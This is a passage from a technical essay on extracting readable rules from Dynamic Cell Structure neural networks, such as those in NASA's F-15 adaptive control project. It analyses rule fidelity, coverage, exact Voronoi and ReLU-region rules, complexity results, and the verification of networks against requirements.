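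The output limits may also not describe the network at all. The procedure takes them from the "dependent variable", which the description of the flight data uses to mean the values the network was supposed to learn. If the team used those values, the conclusion of each rule summarises the training data, just as its condition does, and a rule could look right even where the network had learned the cell badly.

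### Later tests at West Virginia University

Fifteen years later Darrah supervised a doctoral dissertation that used the same algorithm, Elsarrar's *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance* (2019). It applied the algorithm to forest fires, the Iris data and death rates in US counties. The dissertation is mainly about putting an expert's rules into a DCS before training, but it also reports results for networks trained in the ordinary way.

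The fire data were 517 records from a Portuguese park, with 12 inputs such as temperature, wind and month. The network had to predict whether a fire had occurred. With 12 cells, the network was right on 73.5% of the test records and the rules were right on 75.8%. With six cells, the network was right on 67.6% and the rules on 71.7%. Elsarrar does not report how often the network and the rules agreed.

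The rules seem to do better than the network here, but they were probably scored on fewer records. For six cells, the printed decimals fit 46 correct answers out of 68 for the network and 38 out of 53 for the rules. If so, the rules left 15 records unclassified and got fewer right, and their percentage is higher only because the 15 don't count. They can't have matched the network on more than 78% of the records. The best pair of inputs, day of the week and rain, gave 81.5% for the network and 65.7% for the rules. These decimals fit 106 out of 130 and 44 out of 67, which would mean that the rules had no answer for almost half of the test records. (Elsarrar describes the figures as averages over several runs, but they look like results of single ones.)

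On Iris, Elsarrar limited the DCS to four neurons, trained it ten times on a random three quarters of the flowers, and tested it on the rest. The network averaged 92.4% and the rules 90.2%. That looks like close agreement, but it need not be. If the network is right on a share $a$ of some inputs and the rules on a share $b$ of the same inputs, their fidelity $f$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$a+b-1\;\le\; f\;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

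The rules' fidelity to the network could be anywhere from 82.6% to 97.8%. It would be 82.6% if the rules and the network never misclassified the same flower. Accuracies above 90% are therefore compatible with a fidelity barely higher than the 82% from 2004.

Elsarrar reports how often the rules agreed with the network only for the county data. The network classified mortality in each of 3,058 counties as low, average or high. A sociologist who had studied the data chose 12 input variables in three groups of four. The social group includes violent crime and health insurance, the economic group includes education and income, and the access group includes internet service and voter turnout. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, so it counts a county that no rule covers as a disagreement.

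| Inputs | Network correct | Rules correct | Agreement where both gave an answer | Counties where both gave an answer | Agreement over all counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 65.2% | 67.4% | 99.4% | 89.8% | 89% |
| Economic and social | 67.2% | 67.8% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 92% |
| Economic and access | 63.6% | 64.0% | 99.6% | 93.0% | 93% |
| Social and access | 78.6% | 49.2% | 79.0% | 7.8% | 6% |
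| Economic | 67.4% | 67.4% | 100% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Social | 67.2% | 67.2% | 100% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Access | 73.0% | 56.4% | 98.0% | 30.6% | 30% |

These are averages of five runs. Several rows are much better than the 2004 Iris result, and the rules matched the network almost perfectly when it used only the economic or only the social variables. Each of those networks had four inputs and four cells and was trained on more than 2,000 counties, so each box could be based on hundreds of examples. With so many examples and so few cells, gaps should be rare.

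The rules for the access variables covered fewer than a third of the counties, even though the number of inputs was the same.

The rules' accuracy is calculated only on the counties they cover, so it can be high even when they cover very few. This is clearest in an earlier round of tests, before Elsarrar put the variables on a common scale. With the social and access variables, the network was right for 87.8% of counties and the rules for 87.3% of those they covered, but they covered only 7.2% of counties. With the access variables alone, the network was right 85.4% of the time and the rules were right every time, but they covered only 0.7% of counties.

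The same round suggests that the rules miss counties where the network is less accurate. With 20 input variables, the network was right for 59.6% of all counties, and the rules were right for 60.3% of the counties they covered. The rules covered 97.1% of counties and agreed completely with the network on them, so the network's accuracy there was also 60.3%. Its overall accuracy implies that it was right for only about 36% of the remaining counties. This is a rough estimate because it relies on rounded averages and assumes that the network's score includes every county. The result is plausible, though, because inputs outside boxes drawn around the training data are unusual, and a network would be expected to do worse on them.

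Full coverage has a drawback too, because it can make the rules loose. One rule from the 20-variable run accepts counties where anywhere from 22.9% to 98.3% of the housing is occupied, and most of its other limits are about as wide, so hardly anyone could use it to predict what the network will do with a given county.

### How many agreeing tests a rare failure requires

Suppose that engineers solved these problems, settled on a definition of agreement, and found that rules and network agreed on every input they tried. How much this would tell them depends on the number of inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, they need enough tests to push that chance down to 5%:

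$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}$$

| Disagreement rate to exclude | Tests needed, all in agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion |

Even if the rules had matched the network on all 150 irises, the true disagreement rate could still have been one in 50. A flight network needs a far lower rate. The specification called for the pre-trained network to run about 40 times a second, or 144,000 times an hour. At that pace, a disagreement rate of one in a million means about one disagreement every seven hours. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes 3 million tests with no disagreements, or about 4.7 million with one.

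A computer can easily make three million comparisons on a network of some 20 neurons, but finding three million suitable inputs is difficult. The formula assumes that the inputs are independent and occur in the same proportions as in service. Successive moments of one simulated flight are nearly identical, so a recording with millions of entries may hold only a few hundred independent tests. The F-15 system was also meant for aircraft with failures or combat damage, and nobody knows in what proportions inputs would occur in those conditions.

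A large test set may also contain very few of the cases that matter. Sheikhan and Khalili (2010), in *Intrusion Detection Based on Rule Extraction from Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, used the 2004 algorithm to detect attacks on computer networks. They trained on 49,402 connection records with 41 features each and tested on 31,103 more. The system classified 97.2% of the test records correctly. Seven test records were attacks in which someone with an ordinary account tries to seize administrator rights, and the system recognised one (14.3%). Sheikhan and Khalili count this as a success because it was slightly more than other methods achieved. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from below 1% to 58%.

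The study compares the system with other classifiers but not with the DCS behind it, so it doesn't show how closely the rules match the network. The system classified every test record, including attacks of types absent from the training data. Rules with 41 pairs of limits would normally fail to cover some of these records, and the paper does not explain how the system handled them.

Random tests are also a poor way to find narrow gaps. If test inputs were spread evenly over the Mach numbers in the three flight rules, about 0.3% of them would fall between cells 1 and 2. A test with 150 inputs would miss that gap 63% of the time, and it would take almost 1,000 inputs to hit it with 95% confidence. A reader can see the gap by comparing the two rules, and a program can list every gap and overlap by comparing the limits of all the boxes, without running the network. Finding where a box differs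 from its cell also requires the positions of the neurons. Darrah and colleagues planned to refine their algorithm by working from the cell borders.

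## Exact decision regions and the limits of readable rules

The true cell borders follow directly from the positions of the neurons. Computing them takes no training data and no search.

### The border between two cells

An input $v$ belongs to the cell of the neuron at $a$, and not to that of the neuron at $b$, if it is at least as close to $a$:

$$\|v-a\|^2\;\le\;\|v-b\|^2$$

When we multiply this out, $v\cdot v$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

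$$2(b-a)\cdot v\;\le\; b\cdot b-a\cdot a$$

This is a linear inequality, so the border is a straight line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane (the higher-dimensional equivalent) for more. The exact rule for a cell contains one such inequality for each of the other neurons, all joined by "and". *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) describes a Voronoi cell as a convex region bounded by hyperplanes.

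Take neurons at (0, 0) and (2, 1). The inequality becomes $4x+2y\le 5$, or

$$2x+y\;\le\;2.5$$

A box cannot reproduce this border. The points (1.25, 0) and (0, 2.5) both lie on it, where $2x+y$ is 2.5. A box lets each input vary independently, so any box containing both points also contains (1.25, 2.5), where $2x+y$ is 5, far inside the second cell. Interval limits can describe a border exactly only if the two neurons differ in a single input, and a learning rule that moves neurons towards each input will almost never produce such a pair.

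In the F-15 system the inputs also had to be rescaled before distances made sense. If $s_i$ is the amount of input $i$ that counts as one unit of distance, the border is

$$\sum_i \frac{b_i-a_i}{s_i^2}\,v_i\;\le\;\sum_i \frac{b_i^2-a_i^2}{2s_i^2}$$

To see what this looks like for flight data, suppose that the neurons for cells 1 and 2 of the pitching-moment network sit in the middle of their printed boxes, and that 0.1 Mach, 5,000 feet and one degree of either angle count as equal distances. (Both assumptions are invented.) An input is then on cell 1's side of the border if

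$$2.5M-0.0276H-0.32\alpha+0.04\beta\;\le\;0.672$$

where $M$ is Mach number, $H$ is altitude in thousands of feet, $\alpha$ is angle of attack and $\beta$ is sideslip. That is one condition of one rule.

The exact rule settles cases that the boxes left open. None of the three printed boxes covered Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet. With an angle of attack of 2.2° and no sideslip, the rule's left side comes to 0.619, so the input is on cell 1's side. Like the network, exact rules give an answer for every input, including inputs far from any training data. But unlike the boxes, they don't show a reader where the training data stopped.

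The coefficients also need all their digits. Rounding 0.0276 to 0.03 would change the left side by 0.048 at 20,000 feet and move the border by 0.019 Mach, and the two neurons are only 0.025 Mach apart.

### How long the exact rules become

With $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, each exact rule has up to $N-1$ inequalities, and each inequality has $d$ coefficients and a limit, so the complete set contains up to $N(N-1)(d+1)$ numbers. The interval rules have $2Nd$ limits in their conditions, and the neurons' positions are $Nd$ numbers.

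| Neurons | Inputs | Inequalities per exact rule | Numbers in all exact rules | Limits in all boxes | Numbers in the neurons' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 32 | 16 |
| 19 | 4 | 18 | 1,710 | 152 | 76 |
| 22 | 7 | 21 | 3,696 | 308 | 154 |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 108,900 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Even for a network the size of the F-15's, the exact rules can be more than twenty times as long as the positions they come from. An engineer who could not interpret 76 numbers would have 1,710 to read instead. Larger networks of this type existed from the start. Bruske and Sommer's *Dynamic Cell Structures*, which introduced the DCS, used 108 neurons to recognise vowel sounds. Exact rules for that network would need up to 11,556 inequalities.

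These are upper limits, because many of the inequalities are redundant. A distant neuron's border may lie entirely behind a nearer one's, and linear programming can identify these inequalities so that they can be deleted. This helps a great deal with two inputs, because a cell then has fewer than six neighbours on average, however many cells there are. That limit does not hold for three or more inputs, and in some arrangements every cell borders every other.

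Keeping only the inequalities for neurons that the DCS has connected would introduce errors in the same regions that the boxes failed to cover. Learning connects two neurons only when an input arrives that has them as its closest pair, so cells can share a border without a connection where there were no training data.

Software that uses Voronoi cells on a large scale avoids writing them out. Sastry (2025), in *Cellular Learning*, fits linear functions in and around the cells and blends the functions together. The program works from the cells' centres and never computes the full diagram, because the computation would grow too fast with the number of inputs. It has 722,200 adjustable parameters and correctly classifies about 98.2% of a standard set of handwritten digits. Finding the cell that contains a given data point requires only comparing distances, but a reviewer who wants exact rules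 needs a description of every cell, which takes much more computation.

### What 100% agreement covers

In 2005, the West Virginia group followed its interval rules with a geometric algorithm that extracts exact rules. Elsarrar writes that these rules completely capture the network's internal structure and agree with the network 100% of the time.

That figure differs in kind from the 82% for the interval rules on the iris data because it follows from algebra. A rule that restates the nearest-neuron test in another form must pick the same cell as the network for every possible input, whatever the network's size. Tests can still reveal a programming mistake, a rounding error or an unresolved tie on a border, but engineers would not need millions of them to rule out a rare disagreement about the choice of cell.

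Choosing the right cell does not always determine the output, however. In Bruske and Sommer's algorithm, a trained DCS computes

$$y=\sum_i g_i\,o_i,\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{\sigma\|v-w_i\|^2+1}$$

where the sum runs over the best matching unit and its connected neighbours, $o_i$ is the output value stored with neuron $i$, $w_i$ is its position, and $\sigma$ sets how fast its influence fades with distance. Suppose that the neurons at (0, 0) and (2, 1) are connected, that they store the values 1 and 4, and that $\sigma$ is 1. At (0, 0) the output is about 1.67. At (1, 0.4), still in the first cell, it is about 2.16. A rule that identifies the cell correctly and attaches one number to it will be wrong almost everywhere in the cell.

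Exact rules for the output are still possible if each rule's conclusion is a formula, because in a fixed network the list of neighbours is the same throughout a cell. If the 19-neuron F-15 network's 68 connections count each pair once, a neuron has about seven neighbours, and a typical formula would have eight terms, each with its own distance calculation. The formulas would at least show a reviewer where to look for jumps, since the sum can change abruptly at the border between two cells whose neurons have different neighbours.

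For a classifier, whether the cell determines the class depends on how the network assigns classes. If it gives every input the category of the best matching unit, as the West Virginia rules assume, then identifying the correct cell also gives the correct class. Bruske and Sommer's classifiers also used the weighted sum to assign classes, so the border between two classes need not follow the border between two cells.

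All of this applies to a DCS that has stopped learning. One learning step moves the best matching unit and its neighbours, about eight of the 19 neurons. The network has 171 pairs of neurons, and 116 of them include at least one neuron that moved. A single new input can therefore change about two thirds of the inequalities, most of them slightly.

### Exactness against readability

Before they had an exact algorithm, Darrah and colleagues warned in a 2004 paper that explicit descriptions of the cells might become so complicated that they would be no easier to understand than the network's weights. Elsarrar confirms this for the finished algorithm, whose exact rules are "not easily understood by a human", though a computer can run them in place of a fixed network.

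Exact rules are hard to review partly because they are long, but also because their inequalities combine several inputs. In a box, each input has its own limits, so an engineer can check the Mach limits against a requirement about Mach number and then turn to altitude. In the slanted inequality above, whether Mach 0.77 is allowed depends on the other three inputs, and a one-degree change in angle of attack shifts the Mach limit by 0.128. Engineers don't write requirements in that form. Szczepaniak and Pierścieniewski, in *Rule Extraction from Active Contour Classifiers*, say that people are comfortable with box-shaped rules, though they offer this as common knowledge and not as a finding.

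The proposal to review a network by its rules needs rules that are both exact and readable. Exact but unreadable inequalities leave the reviewer with the same problem as the network itself.

Elsarrar suggests using both sets of rules, with the exact ones helping to refine the readable ones. One way to do this is to test each box against the true borders. A weighted sum takes its largest value over a box at a corner, so a program has to check only one corner per border. For cell 1's box, that corner is at the highest Mach number and sideslip and the lowest altitude and angle of attack. The left side of the flight inequality is 0.687 there, above the limit of 0.672, so under the invented assumptions the box extends into cell 2. Lowering the box's upper Mach limit from 0.774 to 0.767 would keep it on cell 1's side of that border.

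If the boxes were trimmed this way at every border, they would never put an input in the wrong cell, but they would cover less. The trimmed box no longer includes the training input that set the old Mach limit, and the strip along each slanted border would have no readable rule. This still seems to me an improvement, because the engineers would know that their readable rules were correct and could have a program list the places where they had none.

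### Simpler networks, local rules and machine checking

Engineers could also start with a network small enough to have readable rules. Brotherton and Chadderdon (1998), in *Automated rule extraction for engine health monitoring*, tried this on jet engine data for the US Air Force. Their network was essentially a nearest-neighbour classifier, like a DCS used for classification. They found that its rules could become incomprehensible as the inputs and the network grew. They used an evolutionary search to choose a subset of the inputs and a network design, balancing statistical performance against comprehensibility.

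Using fewer cells sometimes sacrifices little accuracy. On Elsarrar's forest fire data, a DCS with four cells classified 72.1% of the test records correctly, compared with 73.5% for 12 cells and 67.6% for 16. But even with four cells and four inputs, each exact rule contains three weighted sums. There is also less room to shrink a flight network than a fire classifier, because the DCS adds neurons where its error is largest, and a cap would leave some of that error in place.

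Local rules describe a network's behaviour around one input rather than the whole network. With neurons at (0, 0) and (2, 1), take the input (1, 0), where $2x+y$ is 2. The border between the two cells is at $2x+y=2.5$. If both inputs may change by up to $r$, the sum rises by at most $3r$, so the input stays in the first cell as long as $3r\le 0.5$. The rule "if $x$ is between 0.84 and 1.16 and $y$ is between −0.16 and 0.16, use the first neuron" is short, readable and exact. It would help an engineer who wanted to know why the network did something at one moment of a flight. It would help much less in approving a flight envelope, because covering the envelope would take a great many such boxes, with the smallest along the borders.

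People may not need to read the exact rules, because a program can check them. Darrah and colleagues suggested a model checker, which searches all the possible states of a system for violations of a stated property. In *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor and Darrah (2005) argued that rule extraction itself fits the definition of a formal method, since it uses formal logic to describe the network's software. That argument is much stronger for exact rules, because a proof about inexact rules may not hold for the network.

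Suppose each cell of a DCS has a fixed label, and a requirement forbids the label "large correction" above Mach 0.8. For each cell with that label, a linear program can search for a point that satisfies the cell's inequalities and has a Mach number above 0.8. A network with 19 cells needs at most 19 searches, and each either finds a violation or proves that the cell contains none. If the output is instead the weighted sum over neighbours, the formulas are nonlinear and the check is harder.

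Having a program check the rules keeps them exact, but a person no longer reviews the network by reading them. It also weakens the case for extracting rules at all, because the inequalities add no information to the neurons' positions, which a program could use directly. *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System*, a 2011 chapter by Darrah and Taylor, still describes a planned software tool that would translate a trained network into an equivalent set of rules with "potentially human-readable" logic, although the rules already extracted from the DCS had not been both equivalent and readable.

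### Linear regions in layered networks

ReLU networks, a common type, also divide their input space with flat borders, though like most neural networks they are not built from cells. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Throughout a region where the same neurons have positive sums, the whole network is a single linear formula. That region therefore has an exact rule, with linear inequalities as its condition and the formula as its conclusion.

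An invented network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, has hidden neurons $h_1=\max(0,\,x+y-1)$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,x-y)$ and the output $h_1-2h_2$. We can turn this network into a decision tree by testing whether each neuron is on.

| Is $x+y$ above 1? | Is $x$ above $y$? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | $0$ |
| Yes | No | $x+y-1$ |
| No | Yes | $2y-2x$ |
| Yes | Yes | $3y-x-1$ |

The tree and the network give the same output for every input. The same conversion works for any ReLU network with this layered structure, although the coefficients in the tests for later layers differ between branches. Each test uses a weighted sum of inputs, so an exact tree has the same readability problem as an exact DCS rule. The tree can also have up to $2^n$ leaves for $n$ neurons.

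Geometry rules out many of those leaves. For one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}$$

| Hidden neurons | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 6,196 | 263,950 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 4,087,976 | about 203 billion |

A trained network may have far fewer regions than this, but further layers can divide each region again. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) presents a program that computes the full division of the input space and handles millions of elements in seconds. But the method is impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks, because the number of elements grows exponentially.

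The F-15's pre-trained sub-networks had three to five inputs, which is within that range. They had no linear regions to list because they used the smooth tanh function, but a ReLU network for the same job might well allow a complete list. A program could then check every entry, although no reviewer would read four million of them.

### Which hardness results still stand

Exact rules for which cell a DCS chooses are easy to compute but hard to read. For layered networks, exact rules can also be hard to compute. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles, Boosted Shallow Trees, and SVMs* describes producing rules from such networks as NP-hard. Golea's proofs concern the smallest or best rules, but a simple construction shows that exact extraction can be hard even when the list of rules can be any length.

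The construction uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". A neuron that switches on when $p+q+(1-r)\ge 1$ computes this clause. Each clause gets its own neuron, and an output neuron switches on only when all of them are on, so the network outputs "yes" for exactly the choices that satisfy the whole list. A method that extracts exact rules for "yes", and never includes a rule that applies to no input, would return an empty list exactly when the clauses have no solution, and would therefore solve 3-SAT. If it always ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

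Whether P equals NP is still open, so the NP-hardness results stand, but they concern the worst case, and a particular small network may be easy. Other estimates rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. Researchers used it to argue that other problems need exponential time too. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Any claim that rule extraction must take exponential time now needs another argument if it rests on the hypothesis. The region counts above are geometric facts that don't depend on the hypothesis or on whether P equals NP, and a list with 203 billion entries is too long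 to read however quickly a computer can produce it.

Exact rules of this kind are even harder to extract from transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply together quantities computed from the inputs and pass the results through an exponential function, so the borders between their decisions are generally curved, and no finite list of linear inequalities can reproduce them exactly. Transformers also take thousands of numbers as input, while the 2023 program becomes impractical above eight. Readable rules for a whole transformer would have to be approximations, and a reviewer would need to know their fidelity and coverage, as with the boxes drawn around the F-15's training data.

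## Comparing extracted rules with requirements

Darrah and colleagues compared the interval rules from the F-15 networks with two documents their institute had written for the flight project in 2001. The Software and Interface Requirements Specification stated what the software had to do, and the Interface Control Document described the data passing between its parts. The team wanted to know whether the rules helped reviewers trace requirements and understand the network.

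### What the team checked

The most direct comparison was between ranges. A reviewer can put a rule's limits for each input next to the range that the specification permits. The team also proposed a quick check for zeros. Mach number and altitude never reach zero within their acceptable ranges, so a rule whose limits include zero for either one deserves a closer look. (Sideslip crosses zero routinely, and all three printed flight rules include it.)

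Darrah and colleagues call the range comparison worthwhile because some situations "may lead" to violations, but they report no rule that broke a limit. They also propose other uses for the rules. Reviewers could check that neighbouring rules change smoothly from one to the next, or look for cells that had moved outside the expected ranges after a simulated failure. In a research project with few precise requirements, reviewers could compare the rules with the system's general goals. The paper shows that engineers can make these comparisons, but gives no case in which one caught a mistake.

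### A network that starts at zero

The paper gives one concrete example of a mistake, a poor choice of initial values. A DCS begins with two neurons, and a programmer might well set every input to zero for both. Zero Mach and zero altitude are outside the flight envelope, so these neurons could distort the cells. Darrah and colleagues write that the conditions of the extracted rules would reveal this mistake.

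Whether they would depends on the recorded data, as an invented network with Mach number as its only input shows. Both neurons start at 0. The training inputs lie between 0.70 and 0.90 and average 0.80, and the step sizes are 0.1 for the best matching unit and 0.01 for its neighbour. Whichever neuron wins the first input moves towards the data and keeps winning. After 100 inputs it is at about 0.80, while the other has reached only

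$$0.80\,(1-0.99^{100})\approx 0.51$$

The border is halfway between them, at about 0.65. The second neuron's cell therefore contains every Mach number below 0.65, including zero.

Suppose the recorded inputs include one Mach number of zero, perhaps because the software logged its starting value. That record falls in the second cell, whose rule then begins "if the Mach number is between 0 and 0". A reviewer whose specification sets a minimum of Mach 0.2 would spot the mistake at once.

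Without the stray record, the check misses the badly placed second neuron. That neuron has won no training inputs, so the procedure has no data for calculating its cell's limits. The only usable rule gives a range of 0.70 to 0.90, which is within the specification, but the network still uses the badly placed neuron for inputs below Mach 0.65.

Because the limits come from recorded inputs, the lowest Mach limit in the rules is the lowest Mach number in the training data, which a reviewer could find by sorting the data file. A missing rule would be a better warning, because if there are two neurons but only one rule, one neuron never won an input. By contrast, the outer cells of any DCS extend without limit, so its exact rules would go outside the input ranges however carefully the programmers had initialized it.

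Range checks are more useful for data recorded in flight, because nobody has screened those inputs in advance. The F-15 project planned to simulate failures in the air, which could push the aircraft into conditions the engineers had not expected. A rule outside the expected range would identify the cell that had learned in that region of the input space, and Darrah and colleagues suggest simulating the region further before continuing the project.

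### Which requirements rules can express

Smooth transitions are harder to check than ranges. The printed boxes for cells 2 and 3 of the pitching-moment network almost touch, so the network should give nearly the same output on both sides of the narrow gap. For the angle-of-attack derivative, the rule for cell 2 allows 0.406 to 0.478 and the rule for cell 3 allows 0.274 to 0.405. The change at the border could be as small as 0.0006 or as large as 0.204, a drop of 43%. The near match between 0.406 and 0.405 is weak evidence of smoothness. If the limits come from the training values, they follow one simulated flight in which the derivative changed gradually, and they would nearly meet even if the network's output jumped. Engineers would have to run the network on both sides of the border to find out whether it does.

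Trends are a middle case. A requirement might say that an output must never fall as some inputs rise and others fall. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, treats fuzzy rules such as "if this input is big and that one is small, then the output is big" as statements of this kind. Written out in full, such a rule compares two inputs $x$ and $y$:

$$Ax\le Ay\;\Rightarrow\; N(x)\le N(y)$$

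Here $N$ is the network and the matrix $A$ says which inputs, or combinations of inputs, have to increase.

Interval rules can sometimes show that a network violates a required trend. For example, a requirement might be that the angle-of-attack derivative never fall when Mach number rises and altitude and angle of attack drop. These conditions are met, with no sideslip, in a move from Mach 0.78, 20,100 feet and a 2° angle of attack in cell 2 to Mach 0.80, 19,500 feet and 1.5° in cell 3. Under the printed rules, the derivative is at least 0.406 at the start and at most 0.405 at the end, so it must fall if the rules describe the network accurately. But interval rules can't prove that a network follows a trend, because they don't specify how the output varies inside a box.

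| Requirement | Can interval rules express it? | What else engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output stays within limits | Yes | Evidence that the network obeys the rules |
| Output never falls as an input rises | In part | The trend inside each box |
| No jumps between regions | No | Network outputs on both sides of each border |
| Average error of at most 5% | No | Correct values for a sample of flight conditions |
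| About 40 results a second | No | Timing tests on the flight computer |
| Stable aircraft with good handling | No | A model of the aircraft and the controller |

The last requirement matters most to a pilot, and the reason that rules cannot express it is the feedback loop. The network's output changes how the aircraft moves, and the movement changes the network's next input. In an invented example, an unwanted pitch deviation $e$ changes at each time step according to

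$$e_{\text{next}}=(1.1-c\,g)\,e$$

where $g$ is the network's output and $c$ is the effectiveness of the control surface. One rule covers all flight conditions and puts $g$ between 0.5 and 1.5. With an undamaged surface, $c=1$, the factor in brackets lies between −0.4 and 0.6, and every deviation dies out. If damage reduces $c$ to 0.1, the factor lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At $g=0.5$ the deviation grows by 5% at every step, although the network and its rule are the same as before.

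The rule is still useful to the engineers. Once they have a value for $c$, they can use the limits on $g$, together with a model of the aircraft, to prove that the undamaged aircraft is stable.

### Rule extraction as a formal method

Taylor and Darrah argued in 2005 that rule extraction is a formal method, although the literature had not listed it as one. They defined formal methods as the use of techniques from formal logic and discrete mathematics to specify, design and build software, so that engineers can verify and validate it more thoroughly.

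Rule extraction fits that definition, but so would a program that printed wrong if-then statements about a network, because it would also describe the network in formal logic. Engineers use formal methods because a proof about the formal description also holds for the software, and this depends on how the description relates to the software.

Suppose a model checker proves that every output the rules allow meets a requirement throughout the operating range $E$. The proof carries over to the network if

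$$N(x)\in R(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } E$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of outputs that the rules allow for input $x$. For rules that name a single answer, the rules and the network have to agree everywhere. Interval rules need less, because it is enough for the network's output to stay within the stated limits. Wider limits make this easier to achieve, but they also make it harder to prove anything useful about the rules. And every input in $E$ needs at least one rule.

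The rules for the Iris data matched the network 82% of the time. If a model checker had proved that every classification those rules made had some property, the proof would have guaranteed that property for the network on only 82% of the test flowers.

Engineers can use imperfect rules to decide where to look for faults, although proving that a network has none is more demanding. If a rule breaks a requirement, they can run the network on inputs that the rule covers. Any violation they see is real, however poor the rules are in general.

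To turn a proof about the rules into a proof about the network, engineers would first have to prove that the network obeys the rules. Wurm studied how hard this is for rules of the form $\varphi(x)\Rightarrow\psi(N(x))$, with a condition on the input and a conclusion about the output. A network obeys such a rule only if the rule holds for every possible input. For ReLU networks, checking this is co-NP-complete. A suitably described counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method finds one, or shows that there is none, in polynomial time for every network.

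In Wurm's proof, a suitable description records which neurons are on and which of the rule's inequalities hold. With those choices fixed, only linear conditions remain, and linear programming can quickly decide whether any input satisfies them. The problem is difficult because there are so many possible choices. Checking a trend is no easier in the worst case. To do so, Wurm places two copies of the network side by side, gives one the input $x$ and the other $y$, and treats the pair as one larger network with an ordinary rule.

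Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them at once, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that it determines the output for every input. Overlapping boxes with different conclusions fail the first test and gaps fail the second. For rules with slanted borders, both questions are co-NP-hard. Yet even a consistent and exhaustive set may describe some other network than the one under review. (Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's validity intervals, from the 1990s, were a way of proving proposed rules on the network itself.)

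A requirement such as "if the Mach number is between 0.7 and 0.8, the correction is at most 0.003" is already a rule in Wurm's sense. Engineers who can check extracted rules against a network can check that requirement in the same way, without extracting any rules. Later practice is consistent with this. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) lists solvers, abstract interpretation (which computes bounds on outputs), reachability analysis and model checking as formal methods that apply to neural networks, but not rule extraction.

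### The 2006 book and the 2007 guidance

The West Virginia group did not present rules as sufficient on their own. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility had contracted the institute to produce a comprehensive guide to reviewing adaptive systems, and the first result was a survey of promising methods. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2006) includes the chapter "Rule Extraction as a Formal Method" alongside chapters on hazard analysis, stability, visualization and automatic test generation.

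The guide, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), followed a year later as a supplement to IEEE Standard 1012, which sets out verification and validation tasks for ordinary software. It draws on more than five years of research and a case study of a neural network, and it follows the life cycle of a project from acquisition and supply through development to operation and maintenance. Rule extraction is one of 13 topics in the part on adaptive systems, just before a modified life cycle for developing networks. Operational monitors and stability analysis are separate topics, which makes sense given what extracted rules leave out.

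Rules can be extracted only from a network that has learned something, so extraction can begin during development at the earliest. For a pre-trained network, one extraction after the final training run would be enough. A network that learns in flight would need further extractions during operation.

### Following a network that keeps learning

Each new extraction of rules from a learning network produces another snapshot of the network. *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System*, by Darrah and Taylor, proposes using these rules to monitor a network's state.

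Comparing two snapshots is harder than comparing two versions of a program, because different causes can change a rule in the same way. Suppose a rule first reads "Mach 0.74 to 0.77, correction 0.0020 to 0.0024" and later "Mach 0.74 to 0.79, correction 0.0020 to 0.0031". The border of the cell may have moved, the network may have learned a different correction, or the cell may have received new data while the network's output stayed the same.

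Engineers also have to choose how much old data to keep. If they keep every recorded input and correction, a fixed cell's limits can only widen. For example, if a cell learns a correction of 0.002 in normal flight and a failure then changes the right value to −0.004, the rule will allow anything from −0.004 to 0.002 long after the network has stopped using 0.002. If engineers discard the old data, the rules follow the network more closely but cover less of the envelope.

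A network that keeps learning may also lose what it learned earlier. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, require that learning never make a valid output invalid. Darrah and colleagues had raised the same concern about the F-15, suggesting that the project might want to study whether the network kept its earlier learning after a failure. Snapshots could reveal such a loss afterwards, but it would be simpler to run the network on a fixed list of flight conditions after each period of learning and compare its outputs with the earlier ones. Neither method predicts how the next period of learning will change the network's behaviour. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* cites earlier work with formal methods suggesting that changes in the learning data significantly affect how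 a system behaves.

Repeated extraction would also require software that people outside the original team could use. The team planned to carry out the feasibility study with Prologic through a NASA programme that pairs small companies with research institutions. In the 2011 chapter, the tool takes a formal specification of the trained network and produces a set of rules that other verification programs can check. For a DCS, the specification would have to include the neurons' positions, connections and stored values, and the scaling of the inputs. The chapter, published seven years after the team announced the study, still describes a working tool as the "ultimate goal" of the research.

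### Putting reviewed rules in before training

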